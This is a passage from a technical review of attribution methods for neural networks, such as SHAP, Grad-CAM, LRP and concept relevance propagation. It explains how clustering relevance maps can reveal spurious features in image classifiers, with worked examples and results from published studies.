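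Occlusion can miss a cue if the image contains a substitute for it. In the study by Zech and colleagues, about 36 of the 49 regions in an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. Covering any one of them would leave the rest visible, so the output might hardly change. The occlusion map would then be nearly empty even though information about the hospital determined the result.

SHAP shares the credit between substitutes. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which average each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In the small network, adding x₁ to an empty input raises the logit from 0 to 5, while adding it after x₂ raises the logit from 2 to 5, so x₁'s score is 4, the average of 5 and 3. Adding x₂ first raises the logit by 2, and adding it after x₁ makes no difference, so x₂'s score is 1. If 36 regions were perfect substitutes that together added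 9 to a logit, SHAP would give each a score of 0.25, while occlusion would give each 0.

Exact SHAP values are out of reach for images. Even 49 regions have about 563 trillion subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore tests a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the results. For M inputs, it gives a subset of size s the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten inputs, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. LIME, an earlier method, also fits a linear formula to altered copies of the input, but with a different weighting. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) points out that LIME has to train a new linear model for every sample, which is a burden on large datasets.

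Sampling also affects the distances between maps. If Kernel SHAP tests different random subsets for two identical images, their maps will differ. This variation can hide a weak cue unless the investigator uses enough subsets. Using the same subsets for every image helps because the maps then share part of the error.

Both methods must replace the missing parts with something, which creates the same problem as a baseline. The replacement can itself be a cue. The network in the PASCAL VOC study used plain borders as evidence for "aeroplane", so covering part of a picture with plain blue could raise that score instead of lowering it.

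More computation does not guarantee a better map. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested many methods on eight datasets in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, did not always do better than DeepLIFT alone.

### Losing the sign

Suppose two maps have scores of (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the second score belongs to a watermark. The watermark supports the target class in one image and counts against it in the other. The distance between the maps is 6, but if an investigator takes absolute values, both maps become (2, 3) and the distance is 0.

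In the celebrity photographs described earlier, absolute values could merge pictures with bold and faint watermarks in the same way.

Several methods lose the sign as a side effect of how they compute the map. The gradient maps in the *Breakout* comparison combined the input channels by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative. Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which would turn the two maps into (2, 3) and (2, 0). They would still be 3 apart, but (2, −3) and (2, −0.5) would both become (2, 0).

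To compare how important the features are, Ibrahim and colleagues take the absolute values in each map and then divide the map by its sum. Both example maps then become (0.4, 0.6).

Removing the sign from attribution maps can also help. With the gradient, a white mark on a dark background and a dark mark on a white background may have opposite signs, because brightening the mark's pixels strengthens one and weakens the other. Taking absolute values would bring these two versions of the same cue together. An investigator could cluster the maps with and without signs and check which groups merge.

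### Grad-CAM and small marks

Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, which often has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions. Each channel k of this layer has one value per position, and together these values form Aᵏ. The method averages the gradient of the logit with respect to Aᵏ over all positions to get the channel's weight αₖ. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative values in the sum with zero.

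For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of the map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A tag of 16 by 16 pixels fills a quarter of a cell if it lies inside it, or a sixteenth of each of four cells if it is centered on the corner where they meet. In a horse picture, the rest of the cell might contain a hoof. A cell with a relevant hoof and no tag can have the same score as a cell with a relevant tag and no hoof, and the distance between the two maps at that position would then be zero.

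Each cell of the 20 by 20 grid described earlier covers only 12 by 12 pixels of a 240-pixel map, so a 16-pixel tag would be larger than a cell. Enlarging a Grad-CAM map to the size of the image does not recover the lost detail. If each score is repeated across its square, all distances between maps grow by the same factor of 32, and each map keeps the same neighbours.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid helps when a cue moves slightly between images. A tag that shifts by ten pixels often stays in the same cell, so the maps stay similar. In a map of individual pixels, the two positions would overlap only partly. Grad-CAM is still better suited to large cues, such as water behind a boat, than to small marks.

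Grad-CAM can also highlight places that don't affect the output, because it averages the gradient over positions. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 in two places, but only the first can affect the logit. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the channel's weight is 0.5, and the map gives both places a score of 1. In Rao and colleagues' grid of disconnected images, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly that could not have influenced the output. In a bias search, it could highlight a repeated mark in places where the model does not use it.

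Comparisons between Grad-CAM and other methods are often uneven because most other methods explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same layers, some of the differences in how well the methods located objects disappeared. To test whether Grad-CAM's formula changes the clusters, an investigator should therefore compare Grad-CAM maps with LRP maps of the same layer rather than of the pixels.

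### Adding up the colour channels

People often add up the three colour scores of each pixel. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the pixel's score can also be the average of the three or their maximum absolute value. This choice can remove a colour cue before clustering begins.

Suppose a model relies on the colour of a digit. A pixel in a red digit has channel scores of (6, 0, 0), and a pixel in a white digit has scores of (2, 2, 2).

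| Treatment | Red digit | White digit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the channels separate | (6, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | 4.9 |
| Add them up | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Take the average | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the maximum absolute value | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Summing the color channels can also cancel opposite effects. If red adds 3 to the score and blue subtracts 3, their sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Keeping the channels separate avoids this, but that isn't possible with Grad-CAM, whose maps have only one score per position.

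### Noise and averaging

Noise increases the distance between all maps, including those of images with the same cue. Suppose a mark of 16 by 16 pixels has a relevance of 1 at each pixel, and every pixel in a map of 224 by 224 has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise gives two maps an average squared distance of about 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 630 across pairs. If only one of the images has the mark, that adds 256 to the average, so the nearest neighbours of a marked image will be close to random.

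Shrinking the maps helps a great deal. If the investigator adds up the scores in cells of 16 by 16 pixels and the mark fills one cell, that cell gains 256 points of relevance. The mark then adds 256², or about 65,500, to the squared distance. The noise still adds about 100,000 on average, but this amount typically varies by only about 10,000, so the marked images stand out. Real noise is correlated between pixels, which reduces the benefit.

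SmoothGrad reduces noise in an attribution map by averaging the gradients from many randomly disturbed copies of the image. Rao and colleagues use a simpler method, smoothing the finished maps. This considerably improved Integrated Gradients' ability to locate objects, although the effect depended on the network's design. Either kind of smoothing can blur a cue that is only a few pixels wide.

SmoothGrad's averaging also works for LRP. Zennit computes LRP as a modified gradient, so Anders and colleagues can combine it with SmoothGrad directly. They cannot combine LRP rules with occlusion in this way because occlusion does not use gradients.

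Binder and colleagues studied how quickly averaged LRP maps converge. In theory, the error falls in proportion to 1/√m for both LRP and gradients, where m is the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies. The bound on the error grows with the network's weights for gradients but not for LRP's αβ rule. The αβ bound can still be too wide to be useful. With α = 2, β = 1 and a starting relevance of 1, the guaranteed range of the scores in a ten-layer network is 786,432.

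They then tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they made two separate sets of altered copies, averaged the maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. The table shows how many times larger this distance was for squared gradients than for LRP, with 100 copies and Gaussian noise. Scaling gives every averaged map the same length, so methods with larger scores do not automatically seem less stable.

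| Network | Positive-only rule | α = 2, β = 1 | Positive-only rule, scaled | α = 2, β = 1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 655 | 102 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 3,560 | 1,085 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 21,172 | 2,895 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Most of LRP's large advantage in the raw results therefore comes from its smaller scores. The scaled results are more relevant to clustering, because investigators should normally scale the maps first. LRP is still more stable in most of these results, but on ResNet-50 with 25 copies, LRP with α = 2 was no more stable than the gradient.

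Binder and colleagues tested only how close the averages were, and this stability does not show that averaging improves clusters. Averaging could even remove the cue, because noise strong enough to erase a faint watermark also removes its relevance. Their other set of alterations changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with contrast ranging from half to one and a half times the original. If a hospital's films differ only by being darker or having less contrast, averaging over such changes would combine maps of copies that show the cue with maps of copies that don't. An investigator should choose alterations that leave the suspected kind of cue intact, and compare the clusters from averaged maps with those from single maps.

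### Preferences for certain words and positions

Attribution methods can also produce patterns that have little to do with the data. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this with texts that contained nothing to learn. One dataset consisted of random sequences of 20 full stops and commas, with random labels. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 such sequences. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

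The researchers then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 new sequences and recorded where the highest score fell. Without any preference for position, the highest score should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The distance was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT for the plain gradient, but only 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients.

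The gradient had the most distinctive position preference in five of six combinations of model and artificial dataset. With ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but preferred full stops to commas.

Some of these preferences come from the models themselves. A model trained on random labels can still be more sensitive to some positions than to others, and the gradient may reflect this correctly. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so the models cannot be the only cause.

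Kamp and colleagues also used real sentences about cause and effect. Each text combined three sentences, and the dataset included all six possible orders, so a word that dominated the prediction should have appeared equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. The models performed this task almost perfectly, and the preferences were much weaker. The scores for BERT still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement.

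An attribution method's tendency to score some parts of a text higher does not create clusters if it affects every map equally. For example, adding 0.3 to the first word's score in every map leaves the distances between maps unchanged. The tendency can create clusters when its effect depends on something that varies between texts. If a method tends to give full stops high scores and half of the film reviews in a dataset end without one, the maps may split into two groups by punctuation, even if the model ignores it. Similarly, if a method tends to give the last word a high score, that score falls at a different position in texts of different lengths, so the maps may group by length.

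Recomputing the maps with a different method is a quick way to check for this problem. In the artificial datasets, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was always the one furthest from an even distribution. For word preferences, this was true in four of six cases. A cluster that appears with only one method is therefore more suspect. Deleting the full stops and measuring the logit is a stronger test.

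### Clustering with different methods

There is very little direct evidence on how the choice of attribution method changes the clusters. A good test would change only that method and keep the model, samples and clustering procedure the same. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to this when they applied the same procedure to maps from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME.

They trained a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms from 23 features, such as odour and habitat, and explained 1,000 samples. The network was about 99% accurate. Their clustering uses K-medoids, which is similar to k-means but represents each cluster by one of its actual maps. To compare two maps, they rank the features in each and calculate

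Σᵢ πᵢσᵢ(rank of i in π − rank of i in σ)²

where πᵢ and σᵢ are the scaled scores of feature i in the two maps. This distance is zero if the features have the same order in both. A map with 90% of its relevance on one feature and 10% on another is then no different from one with 60% and 40%.

Each method produced three clusters. With DeepLIFT, spore colour was the most important feature for 54% of the samples, and odour for the rest. On average, eight of the top ten features were the same across the three clusters. Integrated Gradients also ranked odour and spore colour among the top five features, and it placed "population" (how the mushrooms grow together) in the top five for 74% of the samples.

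These results suggest that the two methods describe the model in broadly similar ways. They may still group the mushrooms differently, even though they agree on the main features. The data had no planted spurious feature, so the experiment cannot show which method would be better at finding one. A table of 23 named features also avoids most of the problems described above, including coarse grids, colour channels and cues that move.

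Comparing average maps is a poor substitute for comparing clusters, because clustering uses the individual maps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a model that takes many channels of medical signals as input. The two methods' overall channel rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but for some channels that were important overall, agreement in individual samples was relatively low. These differences could change the clusters.

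Most of the following comparison is based on the methods' formulas because better experiments are lacking. It assumes that the investigator keeps the signs and colour channels wherever a method provides them.

| Method | Cues it can separate | Cues it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with different rules by depth | Local marks, including black ones if the input rule allows for them | Cues that overlap with the object |
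| Gradient | Cues that switch neurons on or off | Cues that add to the score without switching neurons |
| Gradient times input | Marks with pixel values far from zero | Pixels with a value of zero, and weak cues in deep networks |
| Integrated Gradients | Marks that differ from the baseline, even if making them stronger would change nothing | Marks of the same colour as the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | The same cues as the gradient, with less noise | Faint or fine marks that the added noise destroys |
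| Grad-CAM | Large cues, and cues that move only slightly | Small marks close to the object, and evidence against the class |
| SHAP | Cues that can substitute for one another | Marks that resemble the baseline, and weak cues if there are too few samples |
| Occlusion | A single cue about the size of the patch | Cues with a substitute elsewhere in the image |

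## Relevance in hidden layers and for single concepts

A pixel map shows where relevance falls but not what the model recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird that a network classified as a northern flicker. The heatmap is strongest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but it does not show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both.

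Clustering pixel maps has trouble with cues that change position between images and with different features that appear in the same place. Maps of a hidden layer can help in both cases because its channels respond to features instead of single pixels.

### Five cells and two channels

Suppose a relevance map has five cells, one for the object in the middle of the image and one for each corner. A model recognises horses by the animal itself, but relies entirely on a source tag when the image has one. Four images have a tag, each in a different corner, and the relevance in every map adds up to 5.

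| Image | Object and four corners | Object channel and tag channel |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Tag at top left | (0, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Tag at top right | (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Tag at bottom left | (0, 0, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Tag at bottom right | (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 5) |

The distance between any two of the five-cell maps is √(5² + 5²), or 7.07. The tagged images are as far from one another as from the untagged image, so they do not form a cluster. In a class with hundreds of untagged horses, they would look like four unrelated outliers.

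Suppose that a hidden layer has one channel that responds to horses and another that responds to tags. A convolutional channel applies the same filter at every position, so the tag channel responds to a tag in any corner. The last column of the table shows the total relevance in each channel. These totals are identical for the four tagged images, which are all 7.07 away from the untagged one.

### Stopping LRP at a hidden layer

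LRP already computes the relevance of every neuron on its way from the logit to the pixels, so it needs no new rule for hidden layers. In the small network used earlier, the scores of 3 and 2 for h₁ and h₂ were a hidden-layer map for class A. To get such a map, an investigator stops the backward pass at the chosen layer and stores the scores.

In a convolutional layer, each channel has a grid of positions. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions for a standard image, or 100,352 scores. Clustering images on all of these scores would bring back the problem with the tags, because the tag channel's relevance would appear in a different part of the grid depending on which corner the tag is in. Pooling removes the positions by reducing each channel to one number, usually the sum or maximum of its scores.

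Summing a channel's relevance over positions can rank channels differently from taking the maximum. A channel with a relevance of 3 at one position and −3 at another has a sum of 0 and a maximum of 3, while a channel with a relevance of 1 at six positions has a sum of 6 and a maximum of 1. The sum preserves the layer's total relevance, but opposite effects cancel. The maximum leaves out evidence against the class.

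Pooling can also remove a cue that depends on position. The network in the PASCAL VOC study used plain strips at the top and bottom of the picture as evidence for "aeroplane". A channel that responds to plain blue areas might respond to both the strips and the sky, and after pooling the two would be indistinguishable.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a real counterpart to the five-cell example. They trained a ResNet-50 network to diagnose skin lesions from photographs, some of which include a ruler. For the melanoma images, they compared pixel maps with maps from the third of the network's four main blocks, taking the maximum in each channel. Some of the pixel maps formed a cluster of images with a dark circle around the lesion, like the view through a microscope. The hidden-layer maps formed one cluster for the circle and another for rulers.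 The images from the ruler cluster were scattered throughout the plot of the pixel maps.

Part of this contrast was inevitable, because Pahde and colleagues selected the ruler images from a hidden-layer cluster, and images selected that way tend to look closer together in the hidden layer. They also both changed the depth of the maps and pooled them, so the comparison does not show which change brought the ruler images together.

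### Comparing the layers of VGG16

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to several layers of VGG16 for three ImageNet classes. They calculated the separability score τ at each layer with 2 to 32 clusters, then looked at the three clusters that contributed most to the score at the best layer.

| Class | Layer with the highest τ | Notable clusters there |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Input | One computer-generated laptop on a white background, always at the same angle but with different patterns on the lid |
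| Mountain bike | Input | Pictures with a grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Layer 4 | Two clusters of ordinary swimming trunks, followed by one of men's upper bodies |

Anders and colleagues suggest that simple cues separate best near the input and complex ones in deeper layers. A grey border has much the same pixels in every picture, while upper bodies differ in pose, size and position.

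A second experiment supports this idea. The researchers retrained the network to ignore known cues, working at the input, layer 4 or layer 10. This worked best at the input for a pattern of puzzle pieces printed over "jigsaw puzzle" pictures, and at layer 10 for mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

But the three classes are weak evidence for a general rule. In "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to τ were harmless, so the peak at layer 4 may have little to do with the upper bodies. The researchers also show clusters only from the best layer for each class, so it is unclear whether the upper bodies would have formed a cluster at the input too.

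### Why not cluster the activations?

The activations of a layer are the values of its neurons in the forward pass. Clustering them would avoid the backward pass, but they include every feature the layer detects, even those that don't affect the target class's logit. If half of the horse pictures contain a dog and the "horse" logit does not depend on the dog channel, clustering the activations can still split the class by whether a dog is present. Under the 0 rule, the channel's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the logit, so it would be zero.

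Activations also stay the same whichever class we explain. In the small network they are (3, 1), while the relevance is (3, 2) for class A and (6, −1) for class B. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar difference in a version of VGG16. Four of its channels responded to buttons and keys, and their activations were partly alike on pictures of both laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", two channels that responded to round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and one that responded to keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

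Anders and colleagues tested whether a planted cue can be detected from activations, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In one version of the data, they put a small grey square on 25% of the aeroplane pictures. In another, they put it on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, a backdoor attack. They searched the activations for outliers among the pictures labelled "aeroplane". The search identified the relabelled pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but did no better than chance on the genuine aeroplanes with a square.

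A frog labelled as an aeroplane stands out even without the square, whereas an aeroplane with the square still looks like the rest of its class. Spurious features in real datasets usually occur in images of the second kind, which makes them harder to find. However, the search used only the direction in which the activations varied most, and clustering the activations might have worked better.

### Concept relevance propagation

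A cluster of hidden-layer maps may have high relevance in channel 361, which means nothing to the person inspecting it. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, shows where in the image a channel's relevance comes from. It adds one step to LRP:

1. Start from the logit of the target class and propagate its relevance back to the chosen layer.
2. Keep the relevance of one or more chosen channels and set the rest to zero.
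3. Propagate the remaining relevance to the input as usual.

At the chosen layer, the formula for LRP becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) mⱼRⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channels and 0 for all others. The same filter can apply at several layers, for example to trace how a channel for birds on branches draws on earlier channels for wood and feathers.

In the small network, keeping only h₁ for class A gives the map (1, 2), and keeping only h₂ gives (4, −2). The two maps add up to the ordinary map, (5, 0). CRP thus recovers the two opposite effects of x₂ that cancel in the ordinary map.

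Each partial map sums to the relevance of the chosen neuron, here 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. Summing the scores only within a region, such as a watermark, shows how much each channel contributes there.

To show what a channel encodes, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images where it is most relevant to a class, and display only the parts that CRP highlights. They call this Relevance Maximization. The usual alternative is to collect the images that activate the channel most strongly, but a channel can activate strongly without influencing the result.

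They used both tools on an ImageNet picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The images with the strongest activations suggested that the channels most relevant to the watermark responded to white strokes. The images with the most relevance showed more specifically that the model used these channels to recognise written characters. When the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the model's confidence fell, but the watermark was not decisive for recognising the safe.

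They then searched for other classes that used one of these channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Such a search is a practical way to find cues that several classes share. The same channel also helped the model recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it completely would damage legitimate uses.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. They tested each method on a separate group of 25 people.

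| Explanation | Recognised the border's influence | Correctly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident in its answers, and the CRP group found its explanations the least clear. The participants knew which cue to look for, so the study does not show how well CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

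### Prototypes of how a model recognises a class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, combine these ideas in a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). For every training image of a class, they compute a vector ν with one relevance score per channel. They then describe the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters:

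p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the share of cluster i, μᵢ its centre and Σᵢ its covariance matrix, which describes its width and direction. Each centre is a prototype, and the closest training image illustrates it.

Unlike SpRAy, this method can be used to judge new images directly. A low p(ν) means that the model recognised the image in an unusual way, and the difference ν − μᵢ shows which channels it used more or less than in the prototype. In one picture of a flamingo, for example, water had more relevance than usual and the colour red had less.

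The covariance matrix is also a weakness. With 512 channels, it has 131,328 separate values, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images to estimate them from. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. A cluster of 26 watermarked pictures would therefore be a difficult case.

Their results for the ImageNet class "carton" show why the typical images need inspecting as well as the outliers. The most characteristic feature of the class prototype was a grey Chinese watermark laid over the whole picture. A search for outliers could easily miss a cue this common. The outliers included a group of cartons with cats inside, for which the model used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, this group received its own.

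Other prototypes revealed labelling errors, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". Some prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls or white wolves behind fences. The balls and fences are good candidates for spurious features, but a prototype alone does not prove that the model depends on them.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activations by fitting eight prototypes to groups of eight related animal classes. They measured how often a new image matched a prototype of the right class, and how well the method detected images from other, similar classes. The table gives averages over several layers, using the maximum activation in each channel.

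| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, relevance (ε rule) | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Correct matches, activations | 27.5% | 39.5% | 36.1% |
| AUC for outliers, relevance (ε rule) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| AUC for outliers, activations | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Relevance did much better than activations, but this result may exaggerate its advantage for finding bias. If each image's scores explain its own class, they contain information about that class, which would help separate eight classes but not two groups within one class. Activation-based prototypes were also slightly more stable when the researchers changed the training images.

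The ε rule alone did better than the mix of rules usually recommended for pixel maps, which matched only 42.3% to 56.5% of images correctly. Gradient times input did about as well as the ε rule on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as expected, since the two methods are nearly equal in ReLU networks. On EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function, the accuracy of gradient times input fell to 50.8%.

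In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), Heydari, Said and colleagues extended PCX to networks that locate objects and outline flooded areas in drone images. For a car detector, they chose four clusters, which turned out to contain white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training samples and pointed to a data quality problem. PCX also flagged a roof window that the detector had mistaken for a white car, because the channel for car side windows had unusually high relevance.

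These groups mostly reflect ordinary variation in the data, and they come from a very early layer, where colour is likely to dominate. The study therefore shows that the method works for more kinds of model, but not that it is good at finding spurious features.

### Channels with several meanings

The five-cell example assumed one channel for horses and one for tags. If a single channel responded to both, pooling would give all five images the same score, and the scores would no longer reveal the tag. If instead two channels responded to tags, the tag's relevance could fall on one channel in one image and on the other channel in another. The two images could then have the maps (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are again 7.07 apart.

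Both problems occur in real networks. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in ResNet-50 that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. To separate such meanings, they took the 100 images that activated a neuron most and computed how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to each activation. Clustering these scores split the images into more coherent groups than clustering activations did. For a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, activations placed similar landscapes far apart because some also contained aeroplanes or boats. The researchers measured coherence with CLIP, a model that compares images, so it is less certain that people would find the groups more coherent.

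Another solution is to use directions that combine several channels. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for directions with high relevance, instead of those in which the activations vary most. If a contains the activations and c contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation, the relevance of a direction u of length 1 is

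R = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

In the small network, a is (3, 1) and c is (1, 2) for class A. The direction (0.71, 0.71) has a relevance of 6, and the direction at right angles to it, (0.71, −0.71), has a relevance of −1. The two relevances still add up to 5, so changing the directions redistributes the relevance without changing its total.

Chormai and colleagues used groups of such directions to divide the evidence for "basketball" into four parts: the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. An ordinary heatmap would have combined all four. A person still has to choose how many parts to look for and interpret each one.

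### Choosing a layer

Delzer and Bender note that people cannot read the maps of deeper layers, so an investigator who clusters these maps needs CRP or reference images to interpret the clusters. These aids can be hard to read too. Pahde and colleagues brightened some chest X-rays as an artificial cue, which both SpRAy and PCX revealed easily. The cue was not clearly visible when they grouped channels instead of images, comparing how relevant each channel was across the dataset. Grouping channels worked better for rulers, which appeared as a distinct group.

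The best layer depends on the cue and is not known in advance. Pahde and colleagues tested how well different layers could rank images with a known cue above the rest. Later layers identified pacemakers in chest X-rays, but earlier ones failed. For locating a cue within an image, middle layers worked better for timestamps and earlier layers for the dark circle around skin lesions. The best layer for locating a cue was not always the best for finding the images that contained it.

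These tests used activations and required labelled examples of the cue, which an investigator searching for an unknown bias does not have. Choosing the layer with the highest τ is also risky, because harmless groups can raise the score. Clustering the relevance maps for the input and several hidden layers, including early and late ones, is safer. One backward pass produces all of these maps, so only the clustering and inspection have to be repeated for each layer.

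## How often clustering finds known spurious features

Researchers can test a search method by planting a spurious feature in a dataset, or by using data in which one is already labelled, and comparing the clusters with the labels. The source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse pictures served as such a test because Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about it, but it was only one cue in one class.

### Coloured digits

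Anders and colleagues ran a more systematic test on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's images, left all the other images white, and trained a separate model.

A model trained on such data can recognise the coloured images by their colour alone but needs the digit's shape for the other 80%, so the class should split into two groups. The separation was clear for six of the ten digits (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9). The results for 8 and 1 did not fully match expectations, even though 1 was among the clear cases.

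Six out of ten is a modest result for a simple colour cue present in a fifth of the class. One possible reason is that the colour lies on the digit, so relevance falls on the same pixels whether the model uses colour or shape. The two cases can be distinguished only by the three colour channels.

Delzer and Bender show an easier version, in which half of the zeros are red. A t-SNE plot of the spectral embedding has two distinct groups, one for each colour.

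### Ranking ImageNet classes

The separability score τ is harder to test on ImageNet because nobody has a complete list of its spurious features. Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They judged for themselves which classes showed Clever Hans behaviour, then used the AUC to measure how well τ agreed with their judgement.

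Among the 20 highest classes, the AUC was high, so the suspicious classes tended to have higher scores than the harmless ones. In the other two sets, the ranking was essentially random. An investigator can therefore use τ to decide where to look first, but a low score does not show that a class is free of spurious features, because a very common cue, such as the watermark on the "carton" pictures, may leave the maps in a single even group.

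The judgements behind this test were subjective. If the researchers looked at the clusters while judging each class, they would have spotted a cue more easily where the clusters separated well, which would make τ look better than it is.

The sets of 20 classes are also small. If half the classes in a set had a spurious feature and τ did not predict which ones, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.13, so values from 0.24 to 0.76 would be unsurprising. A high AUC in the top set is still informative, but a moderate relationship in the bottom set could go undetected.

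A high score did not always come from a spurious feature either, as the near-identical laptops and the ordinary swimming trunks showed.

### Five datasets with known cues

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a harder task. Many methods for correcting a biased model need to know which training images contain the spurious feature, and labelling them by hand is slow. The two researchers wanted to know whether SpRAy could supply the labels. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

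| Dataset | What the model should recognise | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
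| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, 490 images of one class lack the spurious feature and 10 have it, while the numbers are reversed in the other class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly into 250 and 250, and the other into 490 and 10. Of the ten images in each minority group, eight are for training and two for validation. Follicles was too small to resample, so it kept its natural imbalance, with more than 100 images in each of the smaller groups.

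For each version, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, from random starting weights. Most of these models relied heavily on the spurious feature. On new images, accuracy in the worst group was between 1% and 12% for the four versions of Squares and CelebA Smiling. It was about 40% for the two versions of CelebA Blond, where the models relied less on the spurious feature.

Delzer and Bender then computed CRP relevance maps for the training and validation images. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of preprocessing the maps. They also tried four clustering algorithms and outlined clusters by hand in ViRelAy using t-SNE and UMAP plots.

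### How many of the rare images SpRAy found

The table shows the smaller groups for which the procedure produced labels. The counts of correct images are calculated from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset version | Smaller group | True size | Images assigned to it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
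| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
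| Follicles | Not growing, large | 125 | 92 | 70 (76%) |
| Follicles | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 (63%) |

(The true sizes for Follicles come from the results on label quality and differ from those in the paper's description of the dataset.)

SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in the symmetric version of Camelyon17. These contain five more groups of ten rare images. SpRAy found 58 of the 70 rare images in the seven groups of ten for which it produced labels and none of the 50 in the other five, or slightly less than half of all 120.

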